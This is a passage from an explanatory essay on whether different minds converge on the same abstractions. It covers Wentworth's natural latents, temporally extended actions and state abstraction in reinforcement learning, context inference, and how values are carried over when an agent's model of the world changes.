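Harwood argues that when minds use the same abstractions, this is almost entirely because the minds are similar, and he thinks people have misread the agreement. He says the minds have to be alike in their senses, their surroundings, the pressures and limits that shaped them, and their goals. Restricting the hypothesis to minds that are alike in all four ways could save it, but would bring it close to what he calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that minds share abstractions if they are exactly the same in every respect.

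His example is a game on a grid of six by six pixels, each black or white. The player moves a cursor, can change the colour of the pixel beneath it, and scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can list what to do at each of the 36 positions, but one that has to be short will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half" instead. So whether a program forms these categories depends on its memory.

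Suppose another short program scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. It will probably learn "rim" and "middle" and not need "top half". The two programs have the same senses, surroundings and memory, and differ only in their goals.

The game illustrates well how goals create categories, but it is a poor test of Wentworth's theory. The pixels start in a random arrangement, so no part of the grid gives any information about another. A natural latent therefore has nothing redundant to capture, and the only one over the initial grid is empty. Wentworth's claim is about environments with more structure. Even so, the example should worry anyone who wants to use natural abstractions to describe preferences, because the first player cares about the top half of the grid, and that category can't be derived from the initial grid's structure.

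A reader proposed putting both programs on the same grid, where each would have to learn the other's categories to predict what would happen to the pixels. This seems right, but each category becomes natural only because it already matters to one program's goals. Harwood makes a similar point about honeybees, which recognise a dance that tells them where to find nectar. Humans can learn what the dance means, but that took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees, which is far from converging by default.

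### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth agrees with Harwood about surroundings but disagrees about the rest. He says different senses can lead to different abstractions at first, but the difference matters less as minds become more capable. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, yet all three became useful abstractions once people had instruments to detect them. Another reader mentioned deafblind people who learn to understand speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face.

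His argument about goals and limits is that a mind could do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the level of quantum mechanics, but would need an exponential amount of computation or data. Even an agent that wanted particular atoms in particular places would therefore use natural abstractions to get them there. He expects nearly all highly capable systems to use such abstractions.

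The argument from limited computation is plausible for kettles and walls, because no agent could carry water across a room by tracking molecules. It is weaker for fine distinctions, where several categories may take about the same amount of computation. Restricting the hypothesis to capable systems also makes it harder to refute, because a supporter can attribute any mismatch to one of the systems not being capable enough. To avoid this, researchers have to measure capability separately and check whether agreement rises with it.

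Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend from 2024 continued in 55 language models, using the original 1,024 pictures. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, newer models had improved, but their agreement with a vision network had levelled off. A line fitted to the older models predicted this agreement worse than guessing the newer models' average. On two tests of language prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued. These results count somewhat against Wentworth's expectation that more capable minds overcome differences in their senses. However, the vision network stayed the same while the language models improved, so it may have limited their agreement. The researchers leave improving both kinds of model together to future work.

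Harwood also describes ways to rescue the hypothesis. Alex Altair, another researcher in the field, suggested to him that small changes in an agent's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, so that very different abstractions would require extremely different goals. Another way is to claim only that the world has an objective set of abstractions, without claiming that most minds find it. For example, general relativity may be the right way to think about gravity even if many intelligent agents never learn it. This weaker claim would be much less useful to the theory of preferences, because an agent's options have to consist of things the agent itself recognises.

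### The observer's scale

A critic argued in 2026 that no set of abstractions is independent of the observer, even in physics. To get from the motion of molecules to the laws of heat, physicists group the microscopic states together, and different observers could group them differently. Physicists must also assume that the early universe was in a very special state. Different physical theories apply at different scales, and one doesn't always turn smoothly into the next. Measuring something also requires interacting with it.

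On this account, networks agree because they all learn from a human-scale world. Even all available datasets combined would contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments people designed. Researchers may also notice agreement more readily than its absence. Many vision networks contain edge detectors, which are close to the best possible way to encode small patches of an image. Far fewer researchers look in other networks for counterparts to a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

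Wentworth answers by returning to the gas in a sealed container, where chaos soon makes everything except the conserved quantities useless for prediction. He argues that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas. The answer is convincing for that gas and timescale, but an observer that acted within a billionth of a second could still use other information. What is useful for prediction therefore still depends on the choice of timescale, as it did with the particle in the divided container.

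The critic accepts that minds may agree widely at human scales and that this would be useful. Such agreement would be enough for somebody choosing between tea and coffee. But if human scales and human data explain the agreement, it gives little reason to expect a mind with very different senses and interests to divide the world the same way.

### The missing experiment

When Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, they worried that it had produced no major experiments. Wentworth had originally developed the theory to test the hypothesis, and he had announced the project almost two years earlier. They thought that research on the insides of neural networks was already making progress on the same question without his theory.

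Wentworth replied that he already had many small pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. For the details he was still working out, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. The previous summer he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, based on the idea of information at a distance. He used experiments to find the right theory quickly, rather than to produce an impressive proof for other people.

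His caution about measurement has held up well. The same pair of networks scored 0.135 on 1,024 pictures and 0.008 on 15 million, and it took two years of criticism to work out what the first score meant. But the complaint still applies. There are now large experiments on convergence, mostly by people working on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but none of those described here checks whether the concepts in two networks satisfy mediation and redundancy.

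A direct test would be to train systems with different senses and goals in the same environment, then extract a list of categories from each without using human labels. The lists would then be used to sort the same objects, including awkward ones such as a kettle with its lid off. Extracting the lists is probably the hardest part, since the sparse autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained produced different lists for a single network.

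## From objects to contexts and options

Suppose the search for natural latents has succeeded in a kitchen, and every capable mind identifies the kettle, the water and the tin of tea. Describing a preference for tea over coffee still requires an option, such as "make tea", and a context, the type of situation in which the option comes up, such as "breakfast". Natural latents describe the environment, but options also depend on what the agent can do, and contexts depend on which differences matter to the agent. Wentworth has written less about this step from objects to options and contexts than about any other. The best-developed ideas about it come from reinforcement learning, psychology and philosophy.

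### What natural latents supply in a kitchen

The kettle counts as an object for the same reasons the wooden chair does. The temperature of its water is a natural latent over separate spoonfuls of the water, and whether the kettle is on is approximately a natural latent over its light, noise and steam.

The option "make tea" is harder to obtain than an object. A warm kettle, a wet tea bag and the smell of the mug are each evidence that somebody has made tea, so "somebody has made tea" may well be an approximate natural latent over these traces. But this describes an outcome, whereas an option also depends on what the agent can do. A cat that understood the kitchen perfectly would still be unable to make tea. The traces also don't determine when the choice begins, which could be when the person stands up or only when they touch the kettle.

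Similarly, a latent variable for breakfast could explain why morning light, the smell of toast and people in dressing gowns tend to occur together, but a theorist who uses breakfast as a context also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout it. If the person wants coffee after a bad night and tea after a good one, the theorist needs two contexts, even though the kitchen looks and smells the same on both mornings.

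### Treating a course of action as one choice

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from rewards. In its usual model, the Markov decision process, at each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For a robot in the kitchen, one action might be a slight turn of one joint, so making tea would take thousands of actions.

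Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, showed how to treat a long course of action as a single choice. They called it an "option". To keep it apart from options in general, we can call it a temporally extended action. It has three parts:

- a start set I, the states in which the agent may begin;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the course of action lasts;
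- a stop rule β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For making tea, the start set contains the states in which a kettle, water and tea are within reach. The policy covers filling, boiling and pouring, and the stop rule ends the action when there is tea in the mug. For the agent to give up after ten minutes, the stop rule must also depend on how long the action has lasted, which a more general form of the definition allows. A single turn of a joint also fits the definition, as an action that always stops after one step.

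An agent that knows where each course of action leads can compare them by value. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o)·V(s′) ],

where o ranges over the temporally extended actions available in s, and r(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent expects to collect along the way. The term p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that o ends in s′, with an ending after k steps multiplied by γᵏ. Suppose γ is 0.9, making tea takes five steps and leads to a state worth 1, and making coffee takes ten steps and leads to a state worth 1.5. With no rewards on the way, tea is worth 0.9⁵ × 1 ≈ 0.59 and coffee 0.9¹⁰ × 1.5 ≈ 0.52. The agent makes tea, although it would rather have coffee if both were ready.

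Sutton and colleagues proved that choosing among temporally extended actions, and carrying each through to its end, is always a well-defined decision problem. It differs from the original problem only in that choices take varying amounts of time. If switching becomes more valuable than continuing, the agent can interrupt an action and will do at least as well as it would by always finishing.

This solves the formal part of the problem, because "make tea" can now be one item in a ranking. But the theorem holds for any set of temporally extended actions. "Make tea, but hop on every third step" satisfies the definition just as well, so the agent or the theorist needs some other way to decide which courses of action belong in the ranking.

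### Doorways in a grid of four rooms

Sutton and colleagues illustrated their definition with a grid divided into four rooms, each with two doorways to neighbouring rooms. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three with probability 1/9. They also gave the agent eight temporally extended actions, two for each room, which take it from anywhere in the room to one of the doorways.

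The agent then planned a route to a goal by repeatedly updating the value of every cell. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. When the goal was a doorway and the agent planned with the eight doorway actions, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway actions alone could not solve the problem, because none of them ended there. With both kinds of action, every cell had a good value by the fourth round.

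Sutton and colleagues built the doorway actions by hand, but an agent can also find doorways for itself. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, review several methods that start by drawing a graph. Each state is a point, and a link joins two states if some action can take the agent from one to the other. One method measures how often a state v lies on the shortest paths between other states:

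b(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st,

where σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t and σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v. Suppose two rooms of 25 cells each share a single doorway. There are 1,225 pairs of cells, leaving out the doorway itself, and 625 of them are in different rooms. The doorway therefore lies on every shortest path for 51 percent of the pairs, while cells far from it lie on many fewer. The agent makes such a bottleneck the goal of a new temporally extended action, and learns a policy for reaching it.

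Another method finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the start from the goal. Spectral methods analyse how the probability distribution over an agent's position changes as the agent moves through the graph at random. Some patterns in this distribution fade more slowly than others, and the slowest distinguish regions with few links between them.

Slow patterns also connect doorways with natural latents. A wandering agent's position stops depending on where in the room it started long before the agent changes rooms, just as the position of the particle in the divided container stopped depending on where on its side it started before it crossed the wall. Over a suitable span of time, the room the agent is in is therefore an approximate natural latent between its earlier and later positions. The agent changes rooms at the doorways, so a theory that could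 be used to identify the rooms would also help identify some useful temporally extended actions, such as going to a doorway.

Klissarov and colleagues describe bottlenecks as largely independent of the task, because they depend on how the environment changes and not on the rewards. An agent that can reliably reach a doorway benefits no matter where in the next room the goal is. Bottlenecks are the nearest thing in reinforcement learning to a natural abstraction for options.

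It still depends on the agent's body, because the agent's actions determine the links in the graph. For example, a fly that can come in through the window has little use for the kitchen door. Some methods also consider goals, for example by giving more weight to paths that lead to larger rewards. Most of these methods need an explicit list of states, which makes them hard to apply outside simple settings like grids, since a real kitchen has no such list.

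In the kitchen, having boiling water is the most likely bottleneck, because the paths to tea, coffee, noodles and a hot-water bottle all pass through it. "Boil the kettle" would therefore count as a temporally extended action because of the structure of the environment. "Make tea" is more like the goal in the middle of a room. Few paths lead through a finished cup of tea to anything else, so the main reason to include it is that somebody wants tea.

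### Which states can count as one

Defining contexts requires a rule for merging states, known in reinforcement learning as a state abstraction. Klissarov and colleagues compare several. A strict one merges two states only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of merged states with the same probability. A looser rule requires only that every action have the same value in both states, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Graded versions measure how far two states differ in their rewards and in what follows, and merge those that are close enough.

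All of these rules depend on rewards. Suppose two kitchens are identical except that one has a blue kettle and the other has a red one. An agent that only wants tea can treat the kitchens as the same state, but an agent that likes red kettles can't. If an agent received no reward for anything, even the strict rule would allow it to put the whole world into a single state. Natural latents are defined without rewards, so they would keep hot and cold water apart even for an agent with no interest in either.

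Merging states is also riskier than merging actions. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent will achieve the value it plans for if it correctly predicts the results of its temporally extended actions. An agent that merges states generally has no such guarantee, even if its model of the merged states is correct. For example, "kettle available" might combine a working kettle with a broken one, and an average over the two would not describe either kettle.

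Actions can also determine which states an agent distinguishes. Klissarov and colleagues describe a method by George Konidaris and colleagues that starts with a fixed set of skills and merges states unless the difference between them affects which skills the agent can use or what those skills lead to. An agent whose only relevant skill is switching on a kettle would need to know whether there is water in it, but not which way the handle points. One can also start with a set of merged states and use it to define temporally extended actions, which begin anywhere in one merged state and stop on reaching another.

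Contexts and options can therefore each be derived from the other, but one of them has to come first. Natural latents could provide a starting point that doesn't come from the skills or the rewards.

### Inferring the context

State abstraction describes which situations an agent may safely treat alike, but an agent also has to recognise which situation it is in. Psychologists have modelled this as latent-cause inference, in which a hidden situation produces what the agent observes on each occasion. The agent infers what that situation is, and may conclude that it is new.

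A common version of the model gives these probabilities before the agent looks around:

P(familiar context k) = N_k / (n + α), and P(new context) = α / (n + α).

Here n is the number of earlier occasions, N_k is how many of them the agent has assigned to context k, and α measures how readily the agent adds contexts. The agent multiplies each probability by how likely its observations would be in that context, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

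Suppose somebody has been in the kitchen nine times, always in daylight, with the radio on and other people present, and assigns all nine visits to one context. Let α be 1, so that a new context has a probability of 1/10 in advance. The agent estimates the chance of each feature as (times observed + 1) / (visits + 2), which is 10/11 in the familiar context and 1/2 in a new one. If the features are independent within a context, the tenth visit gives these results:

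| Usual features missing | Probability of a new context |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One | 16% |
| Two | 65% |
| All three | 95% |

Breakfast with the radio off is probably just a variation on the usual breakfast. Someone who is also alone and in the dark is probably in a different situation, and can learn separately what they like to drink in it.

Samuel Gershman, Yael Niv and colleagues tested the idea on rats in 2013. The rats first learned that a shock followed a tone, and then heard the tone 24 more times. One group received no more shocks, a second received five at increasing intervals, and a third received five at decreasing intervals. Weeks later, fear of the tone had returned more strongly in the first and third groups than in the second. According to the model, a rat infers a new context when the shocks end suddenly, so the old association survives and can come back, but if the shocks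 gradually become rarer, the rat assumes the old context still applies and revises what it learned there.

The second and third groups received the same number of tones and shocks, but apparently formed different contexts because the order differed. This poses a difficulty for the convergence claim, since two agents in the same environment may divide it differently because one encountered a change suddenly and the other gradually.

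The number of contexts also depends on α. Before observing anything, an agent expects about 7 contexts over a thousand occasions if α is 1, and about 27 if α is 5. Somebody has to supply the list of features, and if it includes which mug is at the front of the shelf, the agent may create contexts that are irrelevant to what it wants.

Still, the model assumes that a context mediates between the features, as a natural latent does, so a context that also satisfies redundancy is a natural latent over them. "Night" probably comes close, because darkness, quiet and the clock each indicate it. But "a morning after a bad night's sleep" does not, because most of the evidence for it is in the person.

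### Contexts that come with goals

In these models, the agent works out its context and then consults its preferences. Charlie Steiner's *Hierarchical planning* combines the two steps in "context agents". Each context is a small model of the world with its own states, actions and transition probabilities, and a way to infer the current state from the agent's history. The agent plans within its present context and picks the first action of the plan. If the agent can perform that action directly, as with moving a muscle, it does so and returns to its starting context. Otherwise, the action opens another context and sets a goal for that context.

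Someone who needs groceries might plan in terms of "at home" and "go to the shop". Choosing "go to the shop" opens a more detailed context with actions like "put on my shoes". The contexts need not form a strict hierarchy. For example, if the person cycles and their bike light fails on the way, they may decide to buy batteries, which leads back to "go to the shop" with a different goal.

Such an agent has no single utility function over states of the universe. Some of its preferences are in the rules that lead from one context to another. The goal "get some groceries" leads to a context about shopping rather than one about robbing the neighbour, although the goal itself doesn't exclude robbery. This seems to be how people plan, but it means that a list of the agent's stated goals would leave out much of what it cares about.

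Steiner acknowledges that learning new contexts is difficult. A context has to describe part of the world well, and the agent must be able to carry out the context's plans using contexts it already has. If the contexts are to capture human common sense, the agent has to learn them from people and not just from the structure of the world. One reader suggested replacing separate contexts with a large network of models in the mind that activate one another. A context would then be a group of models with few links to the rest. Someone's knowledge of chess strategy might form such a group.

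Shard theory, a 2022 account of how people's values develop, also ties values to situations. A "shard" is a part of the mind's decision-making that past rewards have shaped and that becomes active in situations similar to those in which the rewards occurred. A child who has enjoyed juice may have a shard that becomes active at the sight of a juice pouch and makes the child more likely to plan ways of getting juice. On this view, a tea drinker's preference may hardly exist until something like a kettle activates it. The theory has no agreed mathematical definition of a shard, so it gives no independent way to decide where one context ends and the next begins. One reader asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons move between shards. Another thought most of the theory's correct claims were familiar from earlier work on the brain.

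### Categories that come from goals

Many of these methods use the agent's rewards or goals to draw the boundaries. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) derive the whole division from goals. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things by the purpose they serve. Someone who wants a drink of water may count many different objects as cups, even if they have nothing else in common.

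In this theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. A goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and two distributions belong to the same "telic state" if the goal ranks them equally. If a person only wants to walk to the park, all routes there belong to the same telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, routes that pass the café belong to a different telic state from routes that don't.

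*States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) contrasts this approach, which requires no detailed list of states, with earlier theories that begin with such a list and simplify it. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) examines a drawback of very coarse telic states. If the desired state is too far from the agent's usual behaviour, the agent may be unable to reach it. A more finely divided goal can provide intermediate states that each need only a small change in behaviour.

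The park example shows convincingly that a change of goal can change which distinctions are worth making. But as a foundation for preferences, the theory has the order reversed, because it starts with a complete ranking of distributions over experiences, a far larger set than the tea, coffee and milk it was meant to help list. It also assumes that the agent's actions and observations already come in separate units. It has trouble with vague desires too, like those in Thoma's row of flats, where being indifferent between neighbouring flats does not sort the flats into groups.

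### Aronowitz's argument

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz reaches a less extreme conclusion. She argues that how people divide up possibilities is part of what they value, not just a neutral description to which their values apply.

Her main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha now sincerely rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, but she still divides days at sunset, and when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Her old values still shape the options she considers, and she might eat a different lunch if she instead asked whether to have something spicy.

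One could reply that such divisions merely reflect what an agent values. Aronowitz grants this for a simple artificial agent that has to escape from hedge mazes. Its designer can fix the rewards first and then calculate the best division, meaning the one for which

(expected utility of the best plan made with the division) − (cost of using the division)

is highest. An agent that walks through the maze needs a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs to know their height. Anyone who knew the rewards, the mazes and the costs could work out the division, so it would add nothing to the account of what the agent values.

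She argues that people are different because nobody could derive a person's divisions from that person's present values. Her evidence comes from studies in which people watch a film and press a key whenever a new event begins. They largely agree on the boundaries, in some cases even across cultures, and often place them where somebody moves from one place to another. But Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim found in 2018 that French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction. French tends to use a new verb at such points, while German often does not. Language, upbringing and general habits of perception therefore all influence the division, whatever the person currently wants. Rebuilding the whole division each time a value changed would also be risky and take a lot of effort.

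Aronowitz concludes from this that Masha is ambivalent, because in one sense she no longer cares about mixing meat and dairy but in another she still does. She could resolve the conflict by changing either her division or the values she professes. By the same reasoning, people can learn values from new distinctions. If someone spends time with a brother who loves birds and starts sorting windows by how dangerous they are to birds, this habit gives them some reason to start caring about birds.

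The evidence strongly supports the claim that people's divisions of the world into contexts and options have sources other than their present values. It is less certain that these divisions are themselves a kind of valuing. Masha's question about meat or dairy might be only a habit, like reaching for a light switch where it used to be. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people's past values persist in their divisions, and she is unsure whether her verdict about the birds will seem intuitive.

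Her argument affects the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis in two ways. The wide agreement about where events begin suggests that part of the division comes from the world, or at least from something all people share. But if the rest of the division reflects old or borrowed values, an observer can't list someone's options and then treat the preferences among them as everything the person values.

### Can a division that depends on values support them?

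Preferences have to be about some set of options and contexts, but the choice of that set seems to depend on preferences, which would be circular. One might respond as Wentworth and Lorell did to the circularity worry about dogs, by looking for a set of values and a division into contexts and options that fit each other.

This answer is weaker for values. When a procedure sorts animals by weight, the weights stay fixed while the groups change, so the weights can be used to rule out bad groupings. Values, however, can change along with the division. Masha's religious values fit a division into meat and dairy, and her secular values would fit a division into spicy and mild. Each set of values is consistent with its own division, and only her history explains how she came to be between the two.

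A better way out would be to show that agents with different values have reason to make the same distinctions. A formal treatment from 2023 examines when this is true. An agent observes a state x from a set X, but can pass on only a message m from a smaller set M to the part of itself that chooses an action. The encoder φ turns states into messages, and the policy π turns messages into actions. If U is the agent's utility function, the value of an encoder is the expected utility it allows when the agent uses the best policy:

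U(φ) = max over π of E[ U(x, π(φ(x))) ].

A deterministic encoder sorts the states into as many groups as there are messages. The question is when the same sorting is best for different utility functions.

If utility can depend on states and actions in any way, one sorting is almost never at least as good as another for every agent. A theorem that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell implies that this happens only if the first sorting makes all the distinctions the second makes. Two different sortings into the same number of groups can't meet this condition, so each is better for some agent. For example, an agent rewarded for saying whether the number of tea leaves in the tin is odd would need "odd" and "even" more than "tea" and "coffee".

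Agents can agree on how to group states when they share a world, so that states and actions lead to common outcomes and utility depends only on those outcomes. Suppose each state has a feature with four values and a second, unrelated feature with five. An agent can bring about any outcome by matching an action to either feature, but matching the first works 99 percent of the time, while matching the second always works. Whatever outcome it wants, an agent that can use only four groups should then sort states by the first feature, and an agent that can use five should sort them by the second.

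So agents with different goals can need the same categories. But in the same example, a slightly larger memory leads to categories that share no information with the old ones. In a variant of the example, all agents with room for four groups agree on the groups, but those with room for five do not.

The main general result is that one encoder is at least as good as another, on average over all utility functions, if an agent using it can achieve everything it could with the other, after some relabelling of the outcomes. This assumes that no utility function is more likely than its relabelled versions. For example, suppose an agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of twelve. If one encoder lets the agent secure any of ten of them and another only the remaining two, the first is more useful to an agent that doesn't yet know which outcome it prefers.

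The treatment has limits, most of which its author points out. The examples of agreement come from worlds built to produce it, and the author says the theorems establish an especially weak version of the hypothesis. The sets of states have no internal structure, so there is no notion of distance between states. All agents choose the best policy without using any resources to find it. Real goals are also not spread evenly over outcomes, since people are more likely to want some things, such as a cup of tea, than others.

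### What serves most goals

The results suggest the best reply to the circularity. Natural latents consist of information that is relevant in many places, and such information is useful for many goals because whatever an agent wants is likely to depend on it. For example, whether the water is boiling matters to anyone who wants to make tea or noodles, fill a hot-water bottle or avoid a burn, so an agent has reason to notice it before choosing a drink.

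Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, accepts both sides of this. He defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries for answering a set of queries Q₁, …, Q_N about a system. To measure how badly a summary a does, he compares the true answers with those one would give knowing only a, assuming as little as possible about everything else:

loss = Σ p(Qᵢ) · D( Qᵢ(true system) ‖ Qᵢ(system inferred from a) ),

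where D is the KL divergence and p(Qᵢ) is the weight of each query. A frictionless plane is a good abstraction for someone asking how fast a weight will slide, and useless for someone asking how warm the plane will get. How good an abstraction is therefore always depends on the queries.

Even so, Millidge expects some abstractions to be useful for very many queries, because processes with many random interactions tend to preserve a few kinds of information and lose the rest. This argument, which he presents as intuitive, agrees with Wentworth's and explains how an abstraction can depend on goals in principle but change little between most of the goals that agents actually have.

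According to this reply, the world supplies distinctions that most agents have reason to make, and each agent's values select among them and combine the results. Preferences can then be based on the kettle, the boiling water and the doorway without circularity, because these distinctions don't depend on the agent's preferences. But the selection still depends on values, as does treating "make tea" as one choice and "breakfast" as one context.

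Some of the things people care about may not be in the stock. Suppose the kitchen has two identical mugs, and one was a present from a friend who has died. The owner would be distressed to lose that mug and indifferent to losing the other. The difference between them has almost no effect on anything else in the room, so an agent with other goals would have no reason to record it. A division that served most goals would treat the mugs as interchangeable, but the owner's preferences require a division that distinguishes them.

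## Attaching preferences to the division and keeping them there

Suppose someone secretly swaps the two mugs, so that the owner drinks from the wrong one every morning. The owner doesn't notice and is as content as before, but no longer has what they wanted, because they wanted to have the friend's mug, not just to believe they had it. So besides listing objects and options, a theory of preference has to explain how a preference can be about a particular thing, and what happens to the preference when the agent's picture of that thing changes.

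### What a value refers to

The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the difficulty of connecting values to things. *The Pointers Problem* treats a person as an agent that chooses actions to maximise expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for all the variables in the agent's causal model of the world. The agent observes very few of these variables, so its utility is mostly a function of latent ones. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy can see the friend smile but has to infer the happiness, and the smile may be forced.

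It is hard to say what the inputs to such a function are, but they seem to be high-level things in the person's model that the person also takes to be in the world. They can't be complete physical states, since people valued things long before anybody had heard of quantum fields. They can't be the person's own estimates either, because then a convincing lie about the friend would be as good as the friend's happiness. Wentworth defines the problem as finding which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

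Some preferences are about things that don't exist. A person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but nobody can arrange that if there are no ghosts. Preferences about trees are more promising, because the same pattern occurs in many places. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Natural latents are meant to capture patterns of this kind. Wentworth has added that finding such a pattern only makes it possible to build a pointer to it, and that somebody still has to build the pointer.

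An observer can't solve the problem by watching what the person does, because behaviour depends only on the person's estimates. Someone may hope that a neighbour who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may care about strangers they will never affect. Their choices won't reveal how much these things matter to them.

A helper who wants to act on somebody's values therefore faces a dilemma. If the helper predicts the results of an action with the person's own model, the predictions may be wrong. If the helper uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not even fit into a premodern thinker's model of the world.

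One commenter doubted that an outsider could resolve this with a general rule for matching models, because the right way to carry a value over depends partly on the person's own preferences. This seems right for ghosts. After learning that ghosts don't exist, one person might drop a value about them and another might turn it into a wish to honour the dead, and neither would be making a mistake.

### When the agent's own model changes

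The same dilemma arises for a single agent whose model improves. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered a machine that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its goal has no definite meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. It results from an ontology change, a change in the basic categories of an agent's model.

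A machine could avoid such crises if its goals were only about its own inputs, since these stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build a machine want it to change the world, and any input signal is only a proxy for those changes. The same objection applies in the example of the mugs.

De Blanc's own method translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. Let T₀ˣ be the table of probabilities for moving between states in the old model when the agent takes action x, and T₁ˣ the same table in the new model. The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. The new utility of a state is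 then the average of the old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s)·U₀(o).

To find φ, the method also uses a map ψ in the opposite direction, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other:

ψ·T₀ˣ·φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ·T₁ˣ·ψ ≈ T₀ˣ.

Reading the first condition from right to left, we translate a new state into the old model, perform the action there, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same probabilities as performing the action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar observations. A computer adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured in KL divergence.

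De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end with the same old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place with the old second and third, with a probability of about one half each. Only the right-hand end has a utility of 1 under this map, so the agent still wants to stand there.

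Most people would expect this answer, but the goal was easy to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the places at the ends, but the middle of the five places comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time.

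De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, or agents whose senses or limbs change along with their theories. As niplav points out, attaching values to single states also limits what an agent can prefer. An agent that simply adds up the rewards of the states it passes through can't prefer a history that reaches a good state early to one that contains the same states but reaches the good one late.

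### What the translation theorem adds

De Blanc's program finds the best match it can but doesn't guarantee a good one. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about mediators and redundant variables provides a guarantee. De Blanc's machine is almost an ideal case for the theorem, because temperature is their standard example of a natural latent. Suppose quantum physics makes the same predictions as the old theory about two separated chunks of gas, and its latent variables explain all the dependence between the chunks. The machine can then compute the old temperature from the new theory's variables, even if those variables include no atoms.

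Wentworth and Lorell call this forward-compatibility. A scientist could check today whether a concept is a natural latent, and so learn whether it is likely to survive in a theory nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth and Lorell have in mind cases like gravity, where general relativity has to agree with Newton's theory under ordinary conditions. If an agent attaches a value to a natural latent, the guarantee means that finding a deeper explanation of the same facts won't leave that value without an object.

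The guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old theory already predicted correctly. People often change theories because the old one made a wrong prediction, and the guarantee does not protect a value attached to that part of the old theory. For example, someone who believed in ghosts because of noises in the attic and then finds mice has changed their predictions as well as their explanation.

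The guarantee is also in bits, which don't measure how much a mistake matters. Suppose the theorem limits an agent's remaining uncertainty about whether a bottle contains water to 0.1 bits. The agent could still be wrong about as many as 5 percent of bottles, if it had no idea about one bottle in ten and was certain about the rest. These mistakes would do little harm if the bottles without water contained lemonade, but a great deal if they contained bleach.

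### One option becomes two

Even an exact translation may leave the agent's preferences undetermined. The following example is not from de Blanc or from Wentworth and Lorell. An agent travelling to work prefers the train to a car, and a car to walking. It then learns that cars can be electric or petrol, a distinction it had never made. If "car" was a natural latent and the new model meets the theorem's conditions, the agent can work out from its new model whether any given vehicle is a car, so it has lost nothing it knew before.

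The agent now has four options, which can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. Its view of trains and walking hasn't changed, so it should presumably keep the train above walking, which leaves 12 orders. Only 2 of these have both kinds of car between the train and walking, and they differ in which car comes first. The agent could also treat the two kinds of car as equally good.

The theorem doesn't favour any of these answers. It guarantees that the agent can recover the old category, but the agent's preferences now depend on a distinction within that category. Keeping both cars in the middle isn't always right, though it seems the most cautious choice. If the agent learns that petrol cars are making its neighbours ill, it may reasonably decide that it would rather walk than use one. Provided both kinds of car behaved alike in the model, De Blanc's method would probably match them with the old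 "car" and give them the same utility, which amounts to assuming that the new distinction doesn't matter to the agent.

### niplav's procedure

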